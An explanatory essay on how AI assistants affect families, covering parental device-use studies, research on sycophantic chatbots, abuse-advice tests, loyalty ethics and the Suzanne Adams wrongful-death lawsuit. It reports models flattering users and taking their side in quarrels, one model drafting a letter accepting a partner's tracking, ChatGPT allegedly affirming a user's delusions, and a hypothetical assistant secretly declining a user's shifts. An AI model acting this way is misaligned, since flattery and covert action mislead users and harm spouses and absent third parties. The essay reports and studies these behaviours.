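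They then followed families over several months. According to The Hospitalist, parents of children with more "externalizing" problems, such as aggression and hyperactivity, became more stressed, with standardised effects of 0.12 to 0.16. An effect of 0.15 means that when the first quantity is higher by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between families), the second tends to be higher by 0.15 of a standard deviation. More stressed parents later reported more technoference, with effects of 0.15 to 0.19. McDaniel and Radesky concluded that parents' technoference and children's behaviour influence each other over time. A parent may turn to the phone during a difficult afternoon, and the child may then behave worse to regain the parent's attention.

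If we multiply the two links, a child whose behaviour is one standard deviation worse would have a parent with only about 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations more technoference through stress. This reverse causation is real but seems too weak to explain a correlation like the 0.296 that Zhang and colleagues found, although they measured a different outcome in much older children. Confounding is probably a bigger problem than this kind of reverse causation.

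Deneault and colleagues surveyed 1,303 children in Calgary, Canada, up to three times between the ages of about 9 and 11. The children reported technoference by rating statements such as wishing their parent would spend less time on devices. The researchers compared each child with that child's own usual level, which removes confounding from lasting differences between families, such as income or an anxious temperament. They tested whether a child who reported more technoference than usual at one time had more symptoms than usual at the next.

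Children who were more anxious than usual at about age 10 reported more technoference a year later (0.12). Children who reported more technoference than usual at about age 10 had more trouble paying attention a year later (0.12). Deneault and colleagues suggest that children's anxiety may lead parents to use devices more, and that parents' device use may contribute to children's inattention.

This may be right, but the evidence is weak. The researchers estimated 12 effects, covering anxiety, attention and hyperactivity in both directions over two intervals. Only those two had confidence intervals that excluded zero (a confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well), and both intervals started at 0.001. Neither effect showed up clearly between the first and second surveys. All three surveys took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when families were at home together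 far more than usual. An anxious child may also notice a parent's phone more.

Two other studies followed children over time. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) reports on 747 Norwegian children whom researchers assessed every year from age 5 to age 7. Children's understanding of words grew more slowly when their main parent spent more time on a smartphone. These children are the closest in age to the child in the example family. Measuring growth separates children who are falling behind from those who were already behind at the start, but it doesn't rule out a third factor that slows vocabulary growth, such as a parent who talks less in general.

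Bodrožić Selak, Merkaš and Žulec Ivanković (2025), in *Effects of Parents’ Smartphone Use on Children’s Emotions, Behavior, and Subjective Well-Being*, asked 284 Croatian children, mostly aged 11 to 15, about their parents' phone use and their own reactions to it. Children whose parents used phones more during conversations more often felt angry or sad about it, or gave up trying to get the parent's attention. Those children reported lower wellbeing about half a year later. The researchers asked about the phone use and the reactions only once each, so unhappy children may have viewed their parents more negatively from the beginning. But a child's anger, sadness or giving up matters in itself, whether or not it causes later harm.

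### From phones to assistants

None of these studies measured how a parent's use of an AI assistant affects a child. Cerniglia and Cimino come closest, but their paper is theoretical, and the AI results they describe concern users. In one trial, young adults with symptoms of depression improved after two weeks with the chatbot Woebot. In early evaluations, new mothers liked similar chatbots for being nonjudgmental and available at any hour. These results don't show whether the mothers' babies benefited, though a calmer mother may well be good for a baby. *Parents’ Perspectives on Using Artificial Intelligence to Reduce Technology Interference*, a 2021 survey, asked parents for their views before today's chat assistants existed.

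So for now we have to reason from phones, and it helps to separate a parent's attention from a parent's time.

Typing to an assistant is a lot like texting. The parent looks down, goes quiet and writes something, then reads a reply that may be several paragraphs long. If a parent's silent concentration upsets babies, typing to an assistant should upset them about as much as texting a friend. Speaking to an assistant aloud might be closer to the conversation with the experimenter, which bothered babies less, though a baby may find it odd that nobody else is in the room. These predictions are fairly safe for babies over a few minutes, but they are little more than guesses for a six-year-old over a year.

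An assistant could differ from an ordinary phone by reducing the time parents spend on their devices. Suppose a mother spends 40 minutes on her phone sorting out an insurance claim while her son plays next to her. If an assistant can do it after five minutes of instructions, he gets up to 35 minutes of her attention back. The gain might be largest in poorer households, which, according to the 2021 survey, are especially dependent on mobile devices for getting online. Saving time might also reduce parents' stress, and McDaniel and Radesky's results give some reason to think that less stressed parents would turn to their devices less.

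However, the son benefits only if his mother spends the 35 minutes with him. She might instead answer work emails or do other things she had been putting off. Some of that would be reasonable. Cerniglia and Cimino mention mothers who find that a short break on the phone helps them return to the baby with more patience. But because the time saved may not go to the child, it is a poor measure of what an assistant does for him.

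An assistant that works in the background can also create new interruptions. Under OpenAI's rules, for example, an assistant stops for the user's approval at agreed points in a long task. Four such requests during bath time would be much like the four WhatsApp messages in the 2025 experiment. Palsson's results suggest that bath time is a bad moment for a parent of a toddler to look at a phone. Many requests could wait until the child is asleep. It's unclear whether several short interruptions are worse than one long one. Mikić and colleagues cite two observational studies in which mothers who used their phones for longer were less sensitive to their children, while those who used them more often were not.

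Researchers could test much of this by changing the three-group experiment slightly. They could give every mother the same chore, such as moving a clinic appointment, and have some do it themselves on a phone while others hand it to an assistant. They would then need to observe the whole half hour, not just the minutes of phone use. In the existing experiments, the researchers largely decide how long the interruption lasts, so those experiments can't measure the benefit of a tool that shortens it. To learn about older children, researchers would have to give assistants to randomly chosen parents for perhaps a year and have teachers, who wouldn't know which parents had one, rate the children.

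Even good results from such experiments would leave out the main issue in the example family, which is that a parent who works full overtime (A) is absent from home rather than distracted there. In the phone experiments, the baby can see a mother who doesn't respond. On an evening when the parent is at work, the child is with the spouse, who may respond perfectly well, or may be tired and short-tempered after the fourth bedtime in a row. We can't learn from studies of technoference whether that is better or worse for a six-year-old than having both parents at home with one of them on the phone. The child's score of 2 under full overtime is therefore still an assumption, and an assistant that told the parent "research shows" this plan would harm the child would be making an unsupported claim.

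The research is more informative about plan C, in which the parent works a few evenings and spends more time at home. The child's 6 points under C presumably depend on the parent paying attention to him on the extra evenings at home. If the parent spends them on the phone, or talking to the assistant about next year's shifts, the child may get much less than 6 points' worth of benefit.

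## What one-sided advice does to spouses and relatives

The research on phones is about where a parent's attention goes. What an assistant tells the parent may matter just as much, especially when the parent asks about someone else in the family.

Suppose the parent in the example family has quarrelled with the spouse, who wants no work on Thursdays. That night the parent types out what happened and asks whether the spouse is being unreasonable. Researchers worry about a sequence like this:

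1. The assistant has only the parent's account, which leaves out an earlier promise to keep Thursdays free.
2. It replies that wanting to earn more for the family is understandable and that the spouse could be more supportive.
3. The parent becomes surer of being right.
4. The parent doesn't apologise or offer to swap Thursday for another evening.
5. The parent rates the conversation highly and comes back after the next quarrel. If the developer trains on such ratings, later models may agree even more readily.

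The second step is usually called *sycophancy*, an assistant's tendency to affirm the user more than is warranted. There is fairly good evidence that assistants do this and that users like it. The evidence on what users then do is weaker, and there is almost none on what happens to their spouses.

### How often assistants take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, is the best-known study. The researchers gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be at fault in every post, but the models cleared the writer in 51% of cases on average. On a separate set of 3,027 questions about personal matters, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned 48% more often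 than human advisers did.

The 51% figure alone can't show that the models favoured the user. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that the models could only answer these posts by judging the writer at fault or not at fault. Random guessing would also have cleared about half the writers. The models often failed to identify fault that the forum's readers saw, but the personal questions are better evidence of favouritism because the models could answer them freely.

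*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) describes a cleaner test, which uses pairs of posts that recount the same conflict from opposite sides. A model that clears both writers of blame is siding with whoever is giving the account.

The comparison with humans is also open to dispute. Simanaitis (2026) reports that Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned it in a letter to Science in July 2026. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, the researchers agreed that no single human comparison is perfect, but noted that the result held up against the judgments of paid online workers. They left open how people close to the user would compare. That comparison matters most for a family, because a parent who doesn't ask an assistant will often ask a sister or an old friend instead. The sister may be even more loyal than the assistant, and she too has heard only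 one side, but she probably knows the spouse and will have to face both of them at family gatherings.

Cheng and colleagues ran these tests between March and August 2025, mostly on models that are now old. More recent figures come from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which analyzed about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships. In one common form, Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong. Users also pushed back more often about relationships than about other subjects (21% of conversations versus 15%), and across all subjects Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when they did (18% versus 9%). A parent who responds to a balanced reply by listing more of the spouse's faults is therefore more likely to get agreement.

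Anthropic used these patterns to create training conversations for its next models. In a test that continued real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. That is encouraging, but the grader was a Claude model, and Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

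Assistants can also discuss a quarrel without deciding who was at fault. In *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, Ayad and Mitra (2026) asked four models who was in the wrong in 690 invented conflicts modelled on cases that had divided the Reddit forum. No model declined to answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit verdict about 65% of the time, while the other three more often commented on the situation without giving one. An answer without a verdict is probably safer for a spouse who isn't there to give a different account.

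### What agreement does to the user

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which the forum had judged the writer to be at fault. The disputes were mostly domestic and concerned extended family, household chores, caring for a child and social expectations. Each participant read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their imagined actions. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with an approving or a disapproving chatbot over eight turns.

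Afterwards, they rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, to do something to make things better and to change something about themselves. The table compares people who got approval with people who got disapproval.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
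| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Participant's own conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The preprint covered only the first and third of these, with 1,604 people, and their results didn't change in the final version.

The live chat deserves the most weight because its participants knew the other person and had a relationship to lose. It also had the smallest effect. Willingness to make amends fell 10%, from roughly 4.9 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale. That is a noticeable drop for a single conversation, but many participants were still fairly willing.

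In the imagined disputes, participants also wrote a message to the other person. Cheng and colleagues found that 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an approving one. Nobody sent these messages, but they are the closest the experiments came to something a spouse would receive. Approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. So the parent may not think about the spouse at all during the conversation, even without becoming convinced that the spouse is wrong about Thursdays.

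These experiments had no neutral chatbot, which is a serious weakness. In the live chat, the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Willingness to apologise could have differed between the two groups because approval lowered it, because disapproval raised it, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. Nobody checked who was at fault in the real conflicts either, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

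In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did use a neutral chatbot. They had a program write an ordinary reply and then removed any flattery from it. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make users blame the other person more, or make them worse at taking that person's perspective, than a conversation with the neutral one did. The two teams asked different questions, and a user can feel surer of herself without thinking worse of her husband. Still, this result suggests that a good part of the effect in the earlier experiments came from the disapproving chatbot.

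Ibrahim and colleagues found clearer effects over a longer period. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to use a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or no chatbot. Those given a chatbot discussed personal matters with it 12 times in three weeks. By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They didn't spend less time with others or feel less understood by them. But they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and the researchers think this makes ordinary conversation seem worse by comparison.

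This could affect a spouse even without a quarrel. In another of the team's experiments, people who had talked a problem over with a sycophantic chatbot expected it to take more effort to be understood by someone close to them, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. Both effects were small, and they were weaker for romantic partners than for friends or relatives. Participants had also been asked to name someone they would go to for advice, not necessarily the person they had the problem with. Even so, a parent who feels they have talked about a problem enough with an assistant may never raise it with their spouse.

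### Why users keep choosing it

People like being agreed with. Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more inclined to use the approving chatbot again. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it mostly said it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the other participants to say its advice was the most useful.

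Naveed and Fain found something similar with GPT-5.4-mini, a newer model. Participants rated it as less respectful and less satisfying when the researchers had told it to put accuracy before agreement. Telling it to flatter people didn't measurably improve its ratings, perhaps because the ordinary model was already about as agreeable as people wanted. On one set of questions, the ordinary model agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the accuracy-first version. These participants were discussing public policy or drafting emails, so the result may not apply to advice about a marriage, where people might want more honesty or much less.

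Warning users doesn't seem to be enough. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly reduced their trust in the chatbot, but it didn't reliably change how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. A label might protect the user's opinion of their own judgment, but it does little for the spouse. Changing how the model answers is more promising, though a developer who does so should expect lower ratings.

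### Nobody asked the spouse

All these experiments measured the user, and several more steps must happen before the spouse is affected. A parent who feels less willing to apologise at midnight may still apologise at breakfast, or may do it so grudgingly that it makes things worse. If the parent was right about Thursdays, the spouse may be the one who owes an apology.

The trial that comes closest to studying couples is Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2025), *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda*. It recruited 258 people with a specific problem in their relationship. Half discussed the problem once with Amanda, a chatbot instructed to act as a relationship therapist. The others wrote about a recent disagreement and then considered how a neutral third party who wanted the best for everyone would see it.

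The chatbot group and the writing-exercise group both improved on 13 of 14 measures, including satisfaction with the relationship, and the gains were still there two weeks later. But the chatbot did no better than the writing exercise on nearly all of the measures. The study also had no untreated group, so some of the improvement may have come with time, since people tend to sign up for help when things are bad. The researchers didn't question the participants' partners.

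The trial is still useful evidence that advice from a chatbot needn't damage a relationship. Amanda was instructed to offer empathy and validation, much as a sycophantic chatbot would, but also to ask questions and hold back advice until after at least ten exchanges. By then the user has probably mentioned a few details that don't fit their first account.

Interview findings are also mixed. In *From Content to Strategy* (2026), about half of the participants said that AI had little or no effect on their relationships. Several others said that its interpretation of a conflict with a parent or partner had helped them see the conflict differently. Participants could be mistaken about their own relationships, and their partners might have given a different account.

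Journalists have reported individual cases. Michigan Public's *He said, she said, it said* (2025) follows a reporter who tried ChatGPT as a counsellor with a boyfriend, and quotes a woman who finds its advice better than her therapist's. The Next Web's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming the uninvited third person in people's relationships* (2026) is more pessimistic. It cites a Pew survey in which one in five Americans aged 18 to 29 had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, and a YouGov poll in which 13% of American adults had told a chatbot something they had never told a person. These surveys show that the practice is common, but they don't measure its effect on marriages.

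A story about a couple who split up after one of them started consulting a chatbot can't settle that either. People in failing marriages have more to ask a chatbot about, and reporters don't write about the couples who used one and stayed together. Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates* describes a report that linked romantic AI companions to less stable relationships, but unhappy partners may be the ones who seek out a companion. Romantic companions are also a different product from assistants that give advice.

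To learn more, researchers would need to recruit couples, give one partner either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic assistant for several months, and regularly question the other partner, who wouldn't know which kind it was. It is reasonable to think that sycophantic advice sometimes deprives a spouse of an apology or a fair hearing, but until someone does this study, there is no basis for saying how often.

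### When the other person is dangerous

Speaking up for the absent spouse or relative would be a mistake when that person is abusing the user. If a woman writes that her husband reads her messages and controls her money, she may badly need someone to agree that this is wrong. An assistant that asks her to consider how he feels would be even-handed, but it could help to keep her in the relationship.

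*Same violence, different answer* (Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) tested a case in which agreeing with the user serves her partner. A woman writes that her boyfriend wants to track her location. She has decided she was wrong to refuse, and asks for help with a letter saying it is all her fault. The researchers sent versions of this request to seven models in nine languages.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote the letter in any language. The other five models sometimes wrote it, and they refused more than three times as often in English as in Chinese. In one English reply, Gemini 3.5 Flash warned the woman that her boyfriend's argument was manipulative, then drafted a letter in which she agreed to be tracked. Chang and colleagues count declining to write the letter as part of a protective answer. Not everyone will agree, since she is an adult and may have her own reasons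 for calming him down that evening. But it is hard to defend warning her about the manipulation and then helping it succeed.

Other evidence on abuse is also uneven. In *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs in Response to High-Risk Mental Health* (2025), researchers told models about bruises after fights with a husband. Several models replied with concern, and at least one suggested a domestic violence hotline. Models did worse on more specific questions. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), Chang and colleagues report that experts rated most answers from four models, two of them built for victims of partner violence, as inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe. In *I'm Thinking of Ending Things* (2026), Ungless and Sastry examined existing records of conversations about break-ups and found that the advice put people at risk, particularly those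 leaving violent partners. Good advice has surely helped some users leave, but these studies don't measure how many.

Simply believing the user isn't a safe rule either, because abusers ask for advice too. Chang and colleagues cite research showing that abusers often present themselves as the injured party, and that people who hear this version blame the victim more. A sycophantic assistant would support a controlling husband who feels disrespected as much as it would support the wife he is controlling.

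After their work on warning labels, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, that models ask questions before they validate anything, which seems to suit both situations. An assistant could ask whether the user is afraid of the other person, or whether either of them checks the other's phone. An abuser can lie in reply, but a frightened user may describe the situation plainly for the first time. In the quarrel about Thursdays, where neither person is afraid of the other, it would be more useful to ask what reason the spouse gave.

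## How far loyalty to the user can be justified

An assistant that backs a woman against her controlling husband is being loyal to her, and most people would want it to be. The same loyalty is harder to defend when a parent in no danger asks for a year of evening work and the assistant books full overtime (A) without a word about the child. One general argument for loyalty seems to cover both cases:

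1. People may give their own projects more weight than other people's.
2. Someone who may do this may also have an agent do it for them.
3. Nobody can trust an agent that gives up its principal's interests for the sake of others.
4. Those others have agents and protections of their own.

If all four claims hold, the assistant should choose full overtime, because that plan is best for the parent, and leave the spouse and child to look after themselves. All four are roughly true when the user is selling a car. In a family, the claim about other people's protections is false for a six-year-old, and the other three support less than they seem to.

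### What users may do, and what they may hand over

Few people think a man has to give up the violin because he could do more good by spending those hours at a food bank. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued that people may give their own interests more weight than other people's, but only up to a point.

Suppose the parent in the example family counts each of their own points M times and everyone else's once. Full overtime (A) then scores 10M + 5 and half the overtime (B) scores 8M + 10, so A wins only if M is above 2.5. A parent who counted their own wellbeing double would still have to choose B. If the only alternative were doing nothing (D), any M above 1 would justify A. Nobody knows the right value of M, but the principle that people may favour their own projects clearly doesn't justify A without a further claim about how much they may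 favour them.

Shelly Kagan raised a different problem in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984). If people may give their own interests extra weight, it seems they may also *harm* others for their own gain, not just decline to help them. Most of us accept that a woman may keep her savings when a stranger needs them more, but not that she may take the stranger's. Full overtime falls somewhere between the two. The parent isn't stealing anything from the child, but the child will have far fewer evenings with a parent than now.

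Permissions like Scheffler's also justify less when the person affected is a parent's own child, because they are meant to stop morality from taking over a person's whole life on behalf of the world at large. "I'd rather be at work" is a good enough reason not to coach the local football team. It is a weaker reason for a parent to be out every evening when their son is six, because the parent is already committed to raising him.

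People can delegate only the permissions they have. A man who may not read his wife's letters can't authorise an assistant to read them for him. Likewise, if a parent may not commit their spouse to handling bedtime alone for a year without asking, an assistant acting for the parent may not do it either. The assistant therefore has a reason to ask whether the spouse has agreed, even though it doesn't act for the spouse, because the parent's authority to make the arrangement depends partly on that agreement.

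The limit doesn't help the child as much, because a parent usually does have the authority to decide how a six-year-old spends his evenings. Delegation also raises a subtler problem when the request is vague. The violinist may favour music because it is his own project and he has chosen it. An assistant has no career of its own at stake, so any favouritism it shows has to come from a choice the user made. If the parent types "a year of evening work" without having thought about how much, the parent has not yet made that choice. An assistant that assumes the maximum is then favouring the parent on its own initiative.

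### What trust requires

Suppose the assistant secretly turns down every third shift the parent is offered because it thinks the child needs the time. The parent later notices that money is short, finds the declined offers and stops using the assistant. The parent has been deceived, the family has lost income it was counting on, and the assistant can no longer help the child. This is a convincing objection to secretly serving someone other than the user, but a much less convincing one to openly mentioning the child's needs.

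Research on loyal agents mostly concerns betrayals that would destroy trust. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines loyalty as control over information: a loyal agent doesn't reveal facts the other side could exploit or let the other side's manipulation change its decisions. In its tests, GPT-5.5 disclosed the budget and lease constraints of someone it was helping to rent a home. When giving financial advice, it changed its recommendations in response to fake endorsements and false urgency. Training smaller models against a simulated opponent reduced their per-reply leak rate by 31 to 44 percentage points and improved their performance on the task.

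Users are right to want this. But the set-up includes only a principal, an agent and an opponent. In the tests about leaks, the model's reward is its progress on the principal's task minus half of its leakage score. If the tenant has a daughter who would have to change schools, the effect on her doesn't count toward the reward unless the tenant made it part of the task. So an assistant could keep the tenant's secret from the landlord, do perfectly on these tests, and also ask the tenant whether moving in the middle of the school year is a problem.

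Trust seems to require that the assistant keep confidences, tell the user the truth, and either do what it agreed to do or say openly that it won't. Many human advisers meet this standard while also telling clients things they don't want to hear. It is unclear whether users would accept this from an assistant. Naveed and Fain's participants gave lower ratings to a model that put accuracy before agreement, and some parents would surely find even one question about their children irritating. Such reactions are a commercial problem for the developer, but they don't show that the question is disloyal.

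### Who protects the child?

The fourth claim provides much of the moral justification for loyalty in a negotiation. The seller's agent can push hard because the buyer can walk away, get a second opinion, use their own assistant and rely on consumer law. In court, the other side also has a lawyer, and a judge is there to stop either lawyer from going too far.

The six-year-old has some protection. He has another parent, and perhaps grandparents and a teacher who would notice if he became withdrawn. The state can step in if things get very bad, but child protection services don't act on missed bedtimes. The spouse is also an imperfect stand-in for the parent who wants the overtime. In the example, the spouse scores 6 under both B and C (a few evenings of work), so has no personal reason to hold out for C, even though it is two points better for the child.

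In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), Robert Goodin argues that our special duties to family, friends and clients come from their vulnerability to us. We usually attribute these duties to commitments we made, such as a promise or the choice to have a child. On Goodin's view, if someone's interests depend heavily on what you do, you have a special responsibility to protect those interests, whether or not you agreed to it. If a toddler falls into a swimming pool and a stranger is the only other person there, the stranger has a duty to pull her out because nobody else can.

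In the overtime case, the parent, more than the assistant, is in the position of the person at the pool. The parent knows the child, lives with him and can change the plan at any time, while the assistant may know only that he exists. If responsibility depends on the power to affect someone, the parent bears nearly all the responsibility.

The assistant still has a little discretion. It may choose among the available options when the parent hasn't, and it may notice something the parent missed, such as a work shift on the night of the school play. If it doesn't mention the clash, the child may have no parent in the audience. Mentioning it takes almost no effort, so even a weak duty would require it.

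The argument works better when applied to the developer, since it is odd to say that software has duties. A company's choice of default has only a slight effect on one family's evenings. But if the assistant answers every vague request with the longest possible hours, that default affects a great many children, and only the developer can change it.

One problem with the argument from vulnerability is that it also applies to people outside the family. If the parent takes every available shift, a colleague with three children may lose some, and those children are vulnerable to the parent's choice as well. Goodin can reply that vulnerability comes in degrees, which is true but leaves a lot to judgment. Another problem, more specific to assistants, is that if duties grow with the ability to protect, an assistant that listened in every room would owe the family more than one that only sees a calendar.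 Developers could then present surveillance of the home as a moral improvement. It seems better to say that an assistant should act well on what it already knows and has no general duty to find out more.

A user's vulnerability can also be a reason for loyalty. AI-CARING's *Researchers Highlight Ethical Issues for Developing Future AI Assistants* describes work on assistants for older adults, who depend more on such a system as their health declines. A missed reminder to take medicine matters more than a mistake in helping someone choose a movie. The researchers conclude that the assistant should support the user's goals and not those of a relative or a company. Loyalty therefore protects a frail user against other people, sometimes including the family.

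### Children, teenagers, spouses and frail parents

The term "dependent" covers people in different positions. The differences that seem to matter most are whether they can consent to a plan, whether they can escape its effects, and whether the decision is partly theirs to make.

| Dependent | Can they consent? | Can they leave? | Is the decision theirs? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young child | No | No | No, the parents decide |
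| Teenager | Partly | Hardly | Partly, and more so with age |
| Spouse | Yes, if someone asks | Yes, often at great cost | Equally, on shared matters |
| Frail but competent parent | Yes, if someone asks | Often not in practice | Yes, about their own life |

A young child is the hardest case. He has the strongest claim to have someone else look out for his interests, because he can't do so himself. But the assistant should also be slower to overrule the user about him than about any other dependent, because someone has to decide for him and his parents have the best claim to do it.

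If a father wants to move to another city for work, the assistant can suggest asking his 14-year-old daughter what she thinks before he signs a lease. Her agreement shouldn't settle the matter, though. She depends on him for money, food and a place to live, so she may say yes because she sees no point in saying no.

When helping the user affects their spouse, the main question is what the spouse knows. Suppose a couple has agreed that one of them will work every evening this year and the other will do so next year. The assistant shouldn't reopen that agreement just because the spouse is worse off this year. It would be condescending to treat a competent adult as someone whose wellbeing needs managing. The case is different if the plan works only because the spouse doesn't know about it, as when the user asks for help hiding a loan against the house. The spouse can't object until they find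 out, and by then the money may be gone. Being able to leave the marriage also does little to protect a spouse from small losses, because hardly anyone would divorce over something like the children's bedtimes.

People easily treat a frail parent like a child because both need care. Suppose a daughter asks her assistant to plan her mother's move to a care home. If the mother is competent, she has the right to decide where she lives, even though she may be physically unable to prevent the move. The daughter can decide how many hours of care she herself will give, but she has no authority to decide where her mother lives and so can't delegate that decision to the assistant.

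AI-CARING gives a related example with the older person as the user. Someone may want the doctor's office to know that they need an appointment, but not want their children to know, or may want to tell only one of them. The researchers want the user to control this. A person's claim over their own medical information and home shouldn't depend on who is using the assistant, so it would be strange if the mother lost that control because her daughter was the user.

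These categories aren't fixed either. A competent parent may develop dementia, and the researchers ask designers to plan for changes in a user's cognitive abilities. A spouse who has no income of their own or has a violent partner may be less able to leave than a 17-year-old.

### Lawyers, doctors and therapists

Several professions have had to work out how far loyalty to one person should go when others are affected. None is a perfect model for an assistant, but their rules show that strong loyalty usually has exceptions.

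Lawyers are the standard example of partisan loyalty, but their loyalty has limits. The American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, on which most states base their own rules, forbid lawyers from lying to outsiders about important facts or helping a client commit a crime or fraud. A lawyer may also reveal a client's secrets to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. The rule on advice is more relevant to the overtime case, because it lets lawyers raise moral, economic and social considerations as well as legal ones. If a client wants a will that leaves his disabled son nothing, his lawyer can explain how this would affect the son, then draft the will if the client still wants it.

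That is close to what an assistant could do with the overtime request. But courts don't rely on lawyers' loyalty to their clients to protect children. In disputes over custody or abuse, a judge may appoint someone to represent the child, because the parents' lawyers could both do their jobs well and still neglect the child's interests.

Medical ethicists have debated this question. In *What About the Family?* (1990), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that doctors and ethicists were wrong to consider only the patient when a treatment would transform the lives of relatives. If a very ill man is cared for at home for years, his wife may lose her job and their children the money for college. Hardwig held that relatives' interests deserve equal consideration with the patient's, though the patient will often have the most at stake. He thought patients have a duty to consider their families when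 choosing treatment, and that the family should sometimes share in the decision.

Replying in *The Family in Medical Decisionmaking* (1993), Jeffrey Blustein accepted that patients can owe their relatives consideration, but wanted the final decision to stay with the competent patient. A practical reason to agree with him is that sick people are easy to pressure, and a relative who is tired of caring for them or expects to inherit may not be a good judge of whether treatment is worthwhile.

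Hardwig's position seems more persuasive for overtime than for surgery. One reason to give patients the last word is that the treatment happens to their bodies, and overtime doesn't affect the parent's body in a comparable way. Blustein's position is still more practical for an assistant. A doctor can talk to the family, but an assistant usually has only the parent's account, so if it tried to divide the decision among them, it would mostly be guessing what the others wanted.

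The best-known exception to professional loyalty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a decision of the Supreme Court of California. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police briefly detained Poddar at the psychologist's request, but nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later. The court let her parents' lawsuit go forward. It held that when a therapist knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person, which might mean warning them or calling the police.

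In Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California, the court found that a psychologist could owe protection to a woman his patient had threatened, even though he had no relationship with her. This is the legal idea most favourable to absent parties, but it is narrow because it concerns serious violence. A dissenting judge worried that patients would stop confiding in therapists, and users might similarly stop confiding in an assistant that could report them.

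A therapist's duty to warn outsiders is harder to apply to an AI assistant because of scale. A therapist knows each patient and can ask follow-up questions over several weeks. An assistant talks to novelists, people making dark jokes and people whose anger will pass by the next day. Suppose one conversation in a million reveals a real plan to kill someone, and the assistant catches every such plan but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other conversations. It would raise about a thousand false alarms for each real threat. These rates are made up, but any duty to contact outsiders would face this problem. Having a person review flagged conversations before anyone is contacted would help, but it would somewhat reduce users' privacy.

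### The lawsuit over Suzanne Adams

American courts are considering what a chatbot's developer owes people who never used it. The main case concerns a mother and her adult son.

According to police, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, beat and strangled his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then killed himself in August 2025 in Greenwich, Connecticut, where they lived together. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) report in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* that Soelberg had posted several hours of video of his conversations with ChatGPT. In the videos, the chatbot told him that he wasn't mentally ill and affirmed his suspicions that people were conspiring against him. It also affirmed his beliefs that his mother was monitoring him and that she and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's vents. The public chats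 contain no specific conversation about killing himself or his mother.

Adams's estate sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft in December 2025. The estate alleges that ChatGPT was a defective product that led Soelberg to see his mother as an enemy, and that it should have challenged his delusions and directed him to real help. It also alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into one week. The estate stresses that Adams never used ChatGPT and didn't know what it was telling her son, so she couldn't protect herself. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking at the time and listed safety improvements, but didn't address the merits of the suit. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025), the estate describes the suit in its complaint as the first against an AI company over harm to a third party.

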